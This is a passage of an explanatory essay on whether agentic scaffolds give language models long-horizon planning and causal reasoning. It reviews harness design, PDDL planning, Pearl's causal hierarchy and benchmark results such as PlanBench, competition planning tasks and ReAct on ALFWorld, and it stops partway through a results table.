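# Does agentic scaffolding give language models long-horizon causal reasoning?

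## What a scaffold is, and what planning and causal reasoning require

Agentic scaffolding is the software around a large language model that lets the model work on a task over many steps. It runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, keeps notes, checks results and ends the run. Many engineers call it a harness. A model together with its scaffold is an agent. Familiar examples are coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which read a repository, edit files, run the tests, and go back to the files when a test fails.

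Interest in scaffolds comes partly from doubts about what language models can do alone. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2023) tested two OpenAI models, InstructGPT-3 and GPT-4, on problems about stacking blocks and delivering packages, and found that both fell well short at producing working plans. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, had already argued on general grounds that systems which learn only statistical associations cannot reason about new actions or explain why something happened (*The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, 2019). Critics also worried that a model might retrieve cases that resemble the present one without forming the rule that covers them. Agents now complete long tasks that seem to need planning, causal understanding and abstraction together. Whether the scaffold explains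 their success depends on what these abilities are and on what it means for a scaffold to "give" a model one of them.

### The model and the software around it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes the core of the model as a function with fixed parameters. The function takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. A further procedure converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the list and runs the function again, so an answer of five hundred tokens takes five hundred runs. The list has a maximum length, called the context window, and text outside the window does not affect the next token.

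A language model outputs only text, so nothing happens in the world unless another program reads that text and acts on it. Its parameters don't change during use, so with an empty context, a model that has just failed at a task is exactly the same as it was before. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function alone and count even the sampling rule as scaffolding. In common usage, the model includes the sampling rule, and a bare model takes in text and answers in text, without tools, feedback from an environment or outside memory.

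A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. This training is largely reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with good results more likely. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) split each step of such a system into two factors. Given the history *h*, the model first produces working *z* with probability π(*z* | *h*), and then an action or answer *a* with probability π(*a* | *h*, *z*). The working is ordinary text in the context window, but it can include a trial solution, a check and a change of approach, which engineers also build scaffolds to provide.

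*What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) explains what a scaffold adds by considering what happens when each part is removed. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot inspect or change anything. Without context management, file contents and error messages pile up until they crowd out what the model needs. Without control mechanisms, such as limits and independent checks, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reports in its final message. The argument is conceptual and not based on measurements, but it does explain why builders keep arriving at the same parts.

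A small example shows the parts at work. Suppose the task is to repair a program that miscounts days in leap years.

The prompt contains the task, some rules and a description of each available tool. The model's first output is a request, in a fixed format, to open a file. The scaffold recognises the request, opens the file, appends its contents to the context and calls the model again. The next outputs edit the file and run the tests. If a test fails, the model's next output depends on the error message, which is returned as text. Engineers call this alternation of reasoning, action and observation ReAct. The test suite is a verifier, a check whose result does not depend on the model's description of its work.

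*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes each phase of such a loop. After each tool result, the scaffold checks whether the accumulated context has passed the threshold for compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. A separate store of notes carries information between sessions. The loop ends when the model delivers its final output instead of making another tool call, so the model can stop too early. Other scaffolds also impose a budget, or keep running until the verifier passes the output.

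The difference between a model and an agent is therefore one of degree. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call with no external action as the limiting case of an agent. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment, and U the user or institution that delegates the task. A benchmark score measures the whole system, so changing the available commands or the format of error messages can change the score even if the model's parameters stay fixed.

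People often describe the hard tasks for such systems as "long", which can mean several things. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes horizon, context length and memory. The horizon is a property of the task, the number of successive decisions or actions from start to completion. Context length is a property of the model. Memory is a property of the system, and refers to whether information from one step or session remains available at a later one.

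Each can vary without the others. A scaffold can carry a thousand-step task through a short context window by summarising as it goes, at the risk of discarding something that step 900 needs. A system can have an enormous window and no memory at all, if every session begins blank. A chatbot that stores its user's dietary preferences has memory but may never face a long task. (The research group METR measures horizon in different units, as the time that a skilled human would need for the task.)

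### Planning and abstraction

Planning in the strict sense has an exact definition. A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal, and a set of actions with known preconditions and effects. A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into one where the goal holds. Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. As Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) explain in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file defines the kinds of facts and actions; the task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. In Blocksworld, the standard toy domain, a robot arm moves blocks one at a time, and one of its four actions looks like this:

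```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (ontable ?ob) (clear ?ob) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?ob))))
```

The name `?ob` stands for any block. The arm can put a block down only while holding it. Afterwards the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it, the hand is empty, and the arm no longer holds the block. Any fact not listed in the effects stays the same.

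Suppose a blue block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the blue. One of the sample problems of Valmeekam and colleagues has this form, and four actions solve it: unstack blue from orange, put down blue, pick up orange, stack orange on blue. The goal does not require blue to be on the table, but putting it down makes the next two actions possible. The arm must be empty to pick up orange, and blue must be clear before orange can be stacked on it, which it is not while the arm holds it. Because of dependencies like these, planning requires more than listing sensible moves, and in a plan with hundreds of steps, a single unmet condition can invalidate the rest of the plan.

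A plan can be valid without being efficient. In another sample problem, GPT-4 used six actions when four would have been enough, because it moved a red block that was already clear. This still counted as a success because any valid plan passed the test. Planning researchers call finding any valid plan "satisficing planning" and finding one with the lowest possible cost "optimal planning."

The language's original manual, *PDDL*, limits it to describing the "physics" of a domain, or how the domain works, and leaves advice about how to search for a plan to extensions. A planner, an algorithm that searches through possible action sequences, finds the plan. The domain file gives the planner a world model, a representation that predicts how the environment will respond to each action. The planner can use this model for lookahead, which means simulating what would follow from an action before taking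 it. A planner is sound if it returns only valid plans, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A language model that writes out a plan token by token offers neither guarantee, which is why Corrêa and colleagues run every such plan through a separate checking program.

They also use obfuscated tasks, in which random strings replace all the names while the logic stays the same. This does not affect a classical planner, but a language model loses any help it got from words like "stack" and "truck". The drop in its score indicates how much it relied on them.

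The variable `?ob` makes the put-down action an abstraction, meaning a compact rule, concept or reusable procedure that covers many particular cases. Planning researchers call an action with variables "lifted" and an action with actual objects in their place "grounded". Blocksworld has four lifted actions. Two take one block and two take an ordered pair of different blocks, so *n* blocks yield 2*n*² grounded actions. The largest Blocksworld tasks of Corrêa and colleagues have 477 blocks, so the four lifted actions yield 455,058 grounded ones.

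Procedures can be abstractions too. "Put every block on the table, then build the towers from the bottom up" solves any Blocksworld problem whose goal is a set of towers, though rarely in the fewest moves. *PlanBench* tests whether models can learn such procedures, which it calls plan generalisation. It gives the model a few specific plans, and the model must extract the common procedure and apply it to a new problem with blocks that appeared in none of the examples.

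### Seeing, doing and imagining

A PDDL file gives a planner causal knowledge by stating what each action does, such as "If the arm puts the block down, the hand will be empty." The planner can rely on these rules. Without such a file, an agent seldom gets the rules and must work out what its actions would do from records of what has happened, some background knowledge, and perhaps experiments of its own.

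Pearl sorts the questions that arise here into three levels. The lowest is association, written P(*y* | *x*), which is how likely *y* is given that we observe *x*. For example, sales records alone can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The second level is intervention, written P(*y* | do(*x*)), which is how likely *y* is if we set X to *x* from outside. We can't determine from sales records alone what will happen if the shop doubles the price, because earlier price rises may have happened under different market conditions. The highest level is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a headache that went away after someone took an aspirin would have gone away without it.

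Pearl and others use the structural causal model to give all three kinds of question an exact meaning. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines the model by four parts: background variables U that come from outside the model, variables V that the model explains, a function for each variable in V that computes its value from its direct causes and its background variable, and a probability distribution over U. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a causal graph. An intervention do(X = *x*) replaces the function for X with the constant *x* and leaves the other functions unchanged.

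An invented example shows why the deletion matters. Let Z be whether a person exercises regularly, X whether they take a certain supplement, and Y whether they sleep well. Half the population exercises. Of those who exercise, 80% take the supplement and 70% sleep well; of those who don't, 20% take it and 30% sleep well. The supplement has no effect on sleep. Z is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

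An observer who looks only at X and Y sees an apparently excellent supplement. Among the people who take it, 80% exercise, and among those who do not, 20% do. Hence

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

Now give the supplement to everybody. The function that made exercisers more likely to take it is gone, so the takers are simply the whole population, half of whom exercise:

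P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

Withholding the supplement from everybody also gives 0.5. The gap of 24 percentage points helps predict who sleeps well, but it is useless for deciding whether to take the supplement. At the counterfactual level, if someone uses the supplement and sleeps well, the probability that she would have slept well without it is 1. This is because X does not appear in the function for Y, and everything that does appear there stays the same for her.

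If the observer has also recorded Z, they can calculate the right interventional answer without an experiment. Pearl's formula averages P(Y | X, Z) across the groups defined by Z, weighting each group by its share of the whole population, Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Y | X, Z=*z*) P(Z=*z*). Here the result is again 0.5. But the formula is correct only if the arrows run from Z to X and from Z to Y. Suppose instead that the supplement gives people the energy to exercise, and exercise improves sleep, so that the arrows run from X to Z to Y. With suitable numbers, this second model produces exactly the same joint frequencies of X, Z and Y. But do(X=1) now gives 0.62 and do(X=0) gives 0.38, so an analyst who adjusted for exercise would wrongly conclude that the supplement does not work.

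No number of such records can show which of the two causal models is right. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this point: for almost all structural causal models, data from one level are not enough to answer every question at the higher levels. They add that extra computation does not help. A scaffold that only has the language model think longer about a table of X, Z and Y therefore cannot tell the two causal models apart. A scaffold with a tool for assigning the supplement at random can, because a trial will show either no difference or a difference of 24 points. Background knowledge can also be enough, if the language model has learned from a written report of an earlier trial.

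Confounding can make a harmful treatment look beneficial, as well as create the appearance of an effect where there is none. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors prescribe it based on a symptom that, in this population, only resistant people have. By the example's equations, about 44% of the population survives under the doctors' practice, which is better than under either blanket rule. An agent that recommended the drug for everyone because patients who take it survive more often would lower survival from about 44% to 25%, even though the statistics it relied on were accurate.

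### What it means for a scaffold to "give" an ability

"The scaffold gives the model causal reasoning" can mean three things. The model may learn the ability from the scaffold and keep it when the scaffold is removed. The scaffold may let the model show an ability it already had. Or the model and scaffold together may have an ability that the model lacks, much as a person can multiply ten-digit numbers with pencil and paper but not in their head.

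Educational psychologists met a similar ambiguity when computers entered schools. Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, distinguished effects *with* a computer, meaning better performance while using it, from effects *of* it, meaning lasting changes in the person afterwards. Teaching is an effect *of*, while the other two readings are effects *with* that differ in what the partner could have done alone.

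To show that a scaffold has taught a model something, a study has to train the model with the scaffold and then test it without. Training is needed because a scaffold in ordinary use doesn't change the model's parameters, so anything the model learns from it is lost when the context ends. *SkillScaffold* (2026) inserted written skills, short procedures for a type of task, into the prompt during reinforcement learning. At later stages of training, it retested the model without the skills on training tasks where they had helped early on. Success rose by 65 percentage points on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, and by 17 to 30 points on three other benchmarks, though the uncertainty interval for one of those, WebShop, extended down to zero. The comparison is with an earlier stage of the same model, so some of the rise may be due to further training of any sort.

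*SkillCore* (2026) has a tighter control. It compares two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same records of past work, one with the skill texts deleted and one with them left in. The version trained without the texts still tried to call on a skill in 2.6% of cases, compared with 44.5% for the version trained with them. Judges preferred the work of the version trained without the texts to the original model's 82.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% for the other version.

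The second reading, that the scaffold reveals an ability, is better supported when the bare model sometimes succeeds, or when a small change to the prompt or answer format produces a large gain without adding information about the task. This reading fits Harding and Sharadin's definition, on which a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". The scaffold is then one of the test's background conditions, like the lighting at an eye examination. On GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points.

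A spread like that shows that the score depends on the scaffold. To tell whether the better scaffold brought out an ability the model already had or did part of the work itself, one has to look at what the scaffold contains. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) distinguishes open tasks, which test whether an agent can discover a method, from heavily scaffolded ones, which test whether it can execute and adapt a method it was given. In the supplement example, the model has to solve the causal problem itself if the prompt offers only the records and a tool for running a trial, but it only has to do some arithmetic if the prompt names exercise as the confounder and gives the adjustment formula.

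A model that can do every step of a task but not the whole task would be evidence in favour of the combined system. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) looks for such a case by wrapping a trained model in a harness that can backtrack, then training a student of the same size to imitate the model and harness together. The paper argues that a model able to carry out each step of a harness may be unable to represent the composition of the steps, and it describes a theoretical setting in which such a student provably cannot learn to manage without the harness.

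In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), automatically built scaffolds raised the average accuracy of a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, from 0.488 to as much as 0.763. With the best scaffold, it beat the larger GPT-5.4, which ran without one, on all four benchmarks. Accuracy with this scaffold was highest where its builder could turn the reasoning into fixed rules, so the scaffold's code evidently did much of the reasoning there. Where the builder could not do this, the scaffold performed worse than one designed by humans.

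The same ability can fall under different readings at different times. After training, models in *Training with Harnesses* (2026) did at least as well without the harness as with it, and on a set of legal problems, putting it back interfered with reasoning that the model by then did alone. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that developers now train frontier models with particular harnesses in the loop. A model that plans well on its own today may therefore have learned to do so inside a scaffold. Testing a model without its scaffold shows what it can do now, but researchers would also need its training history to find out where the ability came from.

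## How well language models plan without a scaffold

To measure how much a scaffold adds to planning, we need to know how well the model plans alone, which has improved quickly. In 2023, GPT-4 failed to solve most Blocksworld problems with five blocks or fewer. By May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved more competition-style problems without tools than the programs that won the last International Planning Competition.

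### Blocksworld, plain and disguised

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built PlanBench in 2022 because they found the existing evidence that language models could plan hard to interpret. That evidence came mostly from everyday tasks, such as kitchen chores, where a model may recall a plan from its training text and a human judge tends to accept anything plausible. PlanBench instead uses software to generate random problems, translate them into English, translate the model's answer back, and execute the plan to check whether it reaches the goal. The main test set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve.

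GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them and InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8%. This may be partly because GPT-4 often failed to work out the consequences of moves, which lookahead requires, even when the moves were chosen for it. In another test from the suite, Valmeekam and colleagues gave it a starting state and a list of legal moves and asked what state those moves would produce. It was right 31.8% of the time. GPT-4 did much better (76.8%) on problems that differed from the worked example in the prompt only in the order of the goals, but it could solve those by copying the example's plan.

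The group also wrote disguised versions of the problems, replacing the familiar names with misleading words in "Mystery Blocksworld" and with random strings in another version. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 scored 34.3% on the plain problems, 4.3% with misleading words and 2% with random strings. Having it write out the state before and after each action helped little, raising the plain score to 35.6% and the misleading-word score to 9%. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, later gave GPT-4 a key for translating the disguised names back, and it still solved only 10%. GPT-4 could translate the names and solve some plain problems separately, so if it could have combined the two, it should have come close to its plain score.

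A later paper, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), tested models on 40 Blocksworld problems with none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names of actions and facts replaced by meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, solved 67.5% of the problems with their normal names and 40% with every name replaced. It attempted a plan every time, and the additional failures came from badly formed actions and from actions whose preconditions did not hold. The uncertainty intervals for the two scores overlap slightly because there were so few problems, but the drop is more credible because the same problems were used throughout.

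Kambhampati's group argued from its early results that language models cannot do the search that planning requires. A planner must know which actions are available and what they do, then arrange some of them so that each makes the next possible and none undoes earlier work. Language models have learned a great deal about actions from text, but arranging them requires searching through combinations. Models seem to plan weddings well because the order of the steps hardly matters there, or because readers forgive mistakes. If a user keeps pointing out flaws until a plan works, the user may be doing the planning. On this view, the ordering has to come from an outside planner, or at least from an outside verifier that rejects bad plans.

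Until September 2024 the scores gave little reason to doubt this. The best ordinary language model that the group had tested, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems. On Mystery Blocksworld no model reached 5% unless the prompt included help such as the translation key. Then OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week and found that it solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the Mystery ones and 37.3% of those with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in Logistics, the package-delivery domain, with scores of 94% for normal names and 52% for random ones.

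On 110 larger Blocksworld problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest solutions of 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. When the group made 100 problems unsolvable by adding an impossible goal to each, o1-preview recognised 27 as unsolvable and wrote a complete but necessarily wrong plan for 54. Running 100 problems cost about $42 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every solvable problem in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer. The group concluded that reasoning models should still have their plans checked by a sound verifier, an arrangement they call LLM-Modulo.

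### Competition problems

PlanBench's main test set was too easy for measuring how much the newer models had improved, so Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Plans for some of these tasks have more than a thousand steps.

Each model received the PDDL files for the task, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A task counted as solved only if VAL, a standard plan checker, accepted the answer. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners with half an hour and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition. The figures below are tasks solved out of 45, and "obf." marks the obfuscated version, which is no harder for the planners.

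| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obf. | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obf. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
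| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a grid) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools, tightening nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (deliveries by vehicle) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total of 360 | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. GPT-3.5 solved none, and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released only four months before GPT-5, solved 20. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains the improvement. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model older than GPT-4.1, solved 157, which supports their explanation.

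Gemini solved only 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu. It was well ahead in Childsnack and Spanner but solved only about half as many tasks in Rovers. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini did. Chance also affects the results because each model had one attempt. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random strings than with meaningful names, and it is hard to see how the random strings could have helped. It is therefore safer to conclude from the totals that Gemini is competitive with the best planners than that it is better.

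Several of the language models' plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a Miconic task. Such a plan takes careful bookkeeping but not necessarily much search. An elevator that fetches passengers one at a time solves any Miconic task with about four actions per passenger, and the largest tasks have 470 passengers. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used a similar procedure, putting every block on the table and then building the towers. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. This suggests that much of their success comes from abstraction, in which the model applies a general procedure hundreds of times without losing track.

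Repetition doesn't fully explain Gemini's results. In Floortile, a robot can't cross a tile it has already painted, so painting in the wrong order can trap it, yet Gemini solved more of these tasks than any of the three planners. In Miconic, Gemini failed to solve nine tasks even though the procedure is simple, while all three planners solved every task.

### Did the models recognise the disguise?

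Obfuscation cost Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 tasks and GPT-5 53. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to none. Newer models thus depend much less on familiar names than older ones did. Gemini does have to work harder without them. It wrote substantially more reasoning on obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, so in some cases it may have failed because it ran out of room. (A dispute over models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle turned partly on the same question.)

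Corrêa and colleagues inspected Gemini's reasoning and found that the model often identified the domain, even though every name was a random string. It regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. For example, it could identify Sokoban from a grid with objects to push. It could then draw on whatever its training data contained about solving these domains, in which case the test would no longer measure reasoning from the rules alone.

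The researchers reply that Gemini never recognised the other four domains, and that obfuscation there lost it only four tasks in Childsnack and one each in Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. If recognition had been raising the obfuscated scores, Gemini should have lost noticeably more tasks where it did not recognise the domain. Their figures show that it lost seven in each group, falling from 104 to 97 where it recognised the domain and from 141 to 134 where it did not.

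This is a good answer to the objection that Gemini only recognized the disguised domains. A weaker objection is that a model might have learned how to handle a certain structure without ever naming it in its reasoning, because the tasks were new but used the rules of eight public domains, some of them decades old. Researchers would need to test the models on domains invented after their training to settle this.

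### When every step depends on the last

Models from the same period did much worse on *LongCoT*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It has 2,500 problems written by experts in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem has a short statement and a checkable answer, but solving it requires a network of interdependent steps that takes tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of tokens to work through. Frontier models can manage each step on its own, so *LongCoT* attributes failures to the length and organisation of the reasoning. When the benchmark was released, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Both models have since been superseded, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

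The planning study also tested Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 233 of the 360 tasks, or 65%. The two results are compatible. In a long Miconic plan, dropping off one passenger makes little difference to how the elevator should collect the next, and much of the plan repeats a routine. In *LongCoT*, later steps use the results of earlier ones, so a single wrong value can make many later steps wrong. The number of steps in a plan is therefore at best a rough measure of difficulty, and a model that can write a valid plan of several hundred steps may still fail at a shorter problem whose steps depend more on each other.

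### What training contributes

How language models learn to plan is hard to study directly in frontier models, because their developers do not disclose the training data. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead trained small models from scratch on a crafting game, so that they controlled everything the models saw. In the game, a model has a stock of materials, some of them useless, and must combine the useful ones in the right order to make a target item. The prompt does not contain the recipes, so the model must know them from training. It does see the outcome of each action before choosing the next, so it has slightly more help than a model with no scaffold.

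Their first comparison was between models that learned to name only the next action and models that learned to reason first. The second group stated the recipe for the target, checked which ingredients were missing and worked back to something they could make now. Reasoning raised success from 89.5% to 98.9% on tasks of up to five steps, and by 46 percentage points on tasks of nine steps or more. The researchers credit an internal world model. That seems right but may be incomplete, because the written reasoning also spells out the recipes, which the other models had to infer from examples of play. Part of the gain may therefore come from clearer teaching.

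Men and colleagues found that models could learn the individual steps and still fail at longer tasks. Models trained only on short tasks solved 93% of short tasks in at least one of eight tries, but under 1% of tasks with six to eight steps and none of the longer ones. Adding 5% of the available six-to-eight-step examples to the training data raised success at that length to 52%. For the longest tasks, adding 5% of the available examples raised success from about 3% to 11%, and adding half of them raised it to 79%.

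Models did much worse when their training examples included careless play, in which the player picked materials without working out what the target required. Averaged over all three task lengths, a model trained only on good play succeeded 79% of the time. The success rate was 26% when half of the playing styles in the training examples were careless, and 15% when two thirds were. Both of these models failed almost every time on the longest tasks.

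Men and colleagues then tried to improve the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for finishing the task. This did nothing for the model that had seen only good play, but it lifted the 26% model to between 36% and 40%. The 15% model reached 23% when it practised on short tasks. It gained nothing from longer ones, because it almost never finished them and so was rarely rewarded. Feedback on every token from a teacher model raised the same model to about 34%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly selects good habits that a model has already picked up in pre-training, and is much less suited to supplying missing facts. Even teacher feedback could do harm when the teacher knew different recipes from the student. The student's existing skill suffered, and it did not fully learn the new recipes.

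These are small models in a toy world, and nobody knows how far the percentages carry over to a frontier model. The experiment shows that a network can learn to order its actions from examples, with no planner attached. It also suggests a possible reason why early language models knew so much about actions but planned so badly. Their training text may have contained many descriptions of single steps but few complete examples of long plans with the reasoning written out.

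### Does planning still have to come from outside?

Kambhampati's group had concluded that language models know about actions but are weak at arranging them into plans. PDDL tasks test this arranging ability, because the task files already describe the actions. A model that solves 231 of 360 such tasks with all the names scrambled can arrange actions, so the general claim that language models need an outside planner to do this is no longer true.

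The group was right, however, about the models it had tested. GPT-4.1 still solved almost nothing when it had to answer without writing out long reasoning. A reasoning model can search for a plan as it writes, so reasoning training appears to have moved the search from the surrounding software into the model's own text. A scaffold that passes Blocksworld tasks to a classical planner gives GPT-4.1 an ability it lacks, but gives Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly speed and reliability, along with some additional solutions. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

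The argument for an outside verifier has hardly weakened. Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 plain tasks, and VAL separated the valid plans from the rest. Without such a check, a user would not have known which plans to trust. The score also counts only valid plans, so it doesn't show whether the newer models can recognise an impossible task, which o1-preview did very badly.

The competition tasks leave out much of what makes planning hard elsewhere. Any valid plan counted, however inefficient. Corrêa and colleagues report that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. They did not test planning with durations or numerical quantities. The models also faced no uncertainty, because every action had exactly the effect stated in the file and the file described the starting state completely. A coding agent, by contrast, often discovers halfway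 through a task that a command does something unexpected. Most importantly, the domain file supplied the causal knowledge, so even a perfect score would be no evidence that a model can acquire such knowledge for itself.

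## Acting step by step and looking ahead

An agent without a domain file has to learn what it needs to know as it acts. The simplest scaffolds help by showing the model the result of each action before it chooses the next. More elaborate scaffolds let the model learn from a failed attempt, follow a plan, or compare the likely consequences of several actions before taking one.

### The loop on one small task

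ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as putting a spray bottle on the toilet. The player types commands, and the game replies with only what is visible at the player's current location. A model without scaffolding therefore can't work out where the bottle is, however long it reasons.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way of playing such games that many later agents adopted. In one example, the model first writes a thought that it must find a spray bottle, take it and put it on the toilet, and that the likely places to look are the cabinets, the countertop and the sink. It goes to cabinet 1, where the game lists a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle. It then goes to cabinet 2, sees a spray bottle, and writes a second thought that it should now take it. It takes the bottle, goes to the toilet and puts the bottle there.

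ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all texts. An action from L, called a thought, does not change the game or produce an observation. The scaffold only adds it to the context.

Observations therefore supply facts that the bare model lacks, such as the contents of cabinet 1. Thoughts add no outside facts, but they can still help because the model can build on a conclusion already in its context without deriving it again.

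Yao and colleagues measured the difference with PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, on 134 games. The prompt contained two solved examples, and they tried six combinations of examples for each type of chore. With the thoughts deleted from the examples, the model solved 45% of the games using the best combination. With thoughts, it solved 57% on average across the combinations and 71% with the best one. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, thoughts raised the success rate from 30% to 40%.

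The loop did not improve accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. ReAct with a search tool answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% for written reasoning without search. In a sample of failures that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures without search and none with it. But reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% without search. In one common error, the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

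Suppose the agent fails to find the spray bottle because it searches the cabinets twice and never looks on the countertop. A second attempt with an empty context could easily fail the same way. *Reflexion* (2023) has the model respond to a failure signal by writing a short lesson, such as "check each place once, including the countertop", and adds the lesson to the context of the next attempt. On ALFWorld, this raised success by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds. The lesson draws on the outcome of a whole attempt, which neither a bare model nor a single run of ReAct has. But the method requires the agent to be free to fail and start again, which is less acceptable when it is cancelling someone's flight than when it is playing a game.

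A scaffold can also have the model write a complete plan before its first action. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) calls this full-horizon planning. The plan adds no new facts about the environment, but it can keep the later steps in view as observations accumulate. *Plans Don't Persist* (2026) found that standard agents retain a plan only while its text stays in the context, so an agent can lose its plan when the scaffold trims old text.

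Agents also depart from their plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) tested whether agents carried out every checkable step of their declared plan in order. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, an agent using DeepSeek-V4 did so about 25% of the time. This is a strict standard, and departing from a plan is often sensible, such as when a test shows that the bug is in a different file from the one the agent planned to edit.

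### What drove ReAct's gains?

Yao and colleagues believed that ReAct worked because the thoughts helped the model break down its goal and track its progress. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested this by changing the solved examples in the prompt while keeping the games the same. They used four models that are now old. The figures are percentages of ALFWorld games solved.

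| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| One example from a different chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples from a different chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

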